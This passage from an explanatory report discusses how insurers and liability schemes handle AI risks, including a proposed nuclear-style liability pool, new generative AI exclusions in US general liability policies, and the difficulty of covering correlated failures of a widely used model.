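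Ball thinks a similar pool could eventually work for AI catastrophes. AI has far fewer leading developers than America has reactors, so each would have to pledge more. Six developers would need to pledge about $2.7 billion each to raise $16 billion, which the largest could probably afford.

Weil rejects the nuclear model because a liability cap may help compensate victims but weakens the incentive to prevent a disaster. He adds that regulators know what makes a nuclear plant safe and can require it by law, whereas nobody can yet write such rules for advanced AI. If he is right, an AI pool would guarantee victims some money without the inspections that make nuclear accidents rare.

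### What insurers will cover

Insurers must price these risks, so their decisions are useful evidence of how normal a technology AI is. Moody's notes that, if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI belongs with technologies insurers know well, which spread slowly while evidence about their safety builds up.

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses buy. Verisk, which drafts the standard wording, offers three versions. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, the broadest removes cover for physical injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third removes cover for physical injury and property damage caused by a company's products or finished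 work.

These exclusions are optional. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that more insurers were filing AI exclusions with regulators, but that nobody would know how many were using them until policies came up for renewal. AI Central reports that W. R. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, and that AIG had asked for permission to exclude generative AI but said it had no plans to do so yet.

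Many existing insurance policies still cover AI. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) explains that a self-driving car accident often falls under ordinary liability or product liability insurance, and a biased hiring tool may fall under employment insurance. The law firm compares the new AI exclusions to how insurers handled pollution and cyberattacks, when they removed cover from general policies and sold it separately. An insurer may therefore exclude a risk it can price so that it can charge for it separately.

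Separate AI insurance policies have low limits. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some industry officials want the government to backstop the risk, as it did for nuclear power in 1957.

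Insurers worry most that many customers will claim at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim over an AI error. Their insurer should expect ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the errors are independent, it would see more than 20 claims less than once in 500 years, so it can set a price with confidence. But if all the businesses use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but that one year would use up 100 years of premiums.

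A manager at the insurance broker Aon made the same distinction in comments that AI Central repeats. He said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a fault in a widely used model that led to thousands of claims. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause losses to build up across different types of insurance.

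So insurers can price some AI errors, particularly when they can test the system first. Hindustan Times reports that they often run simulations to estimate how often a system makes mistakes, which amounts to an outside audit that no regulator ordered. But they have not found a way to cover a failure shared by thousands of customers. This is a serious problem for Weil's approach. He would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to an announcement of his February talk (Harvard College, 2026). If the law required $10 billion of cover and nobody sold it, the requirement would work as a ban.
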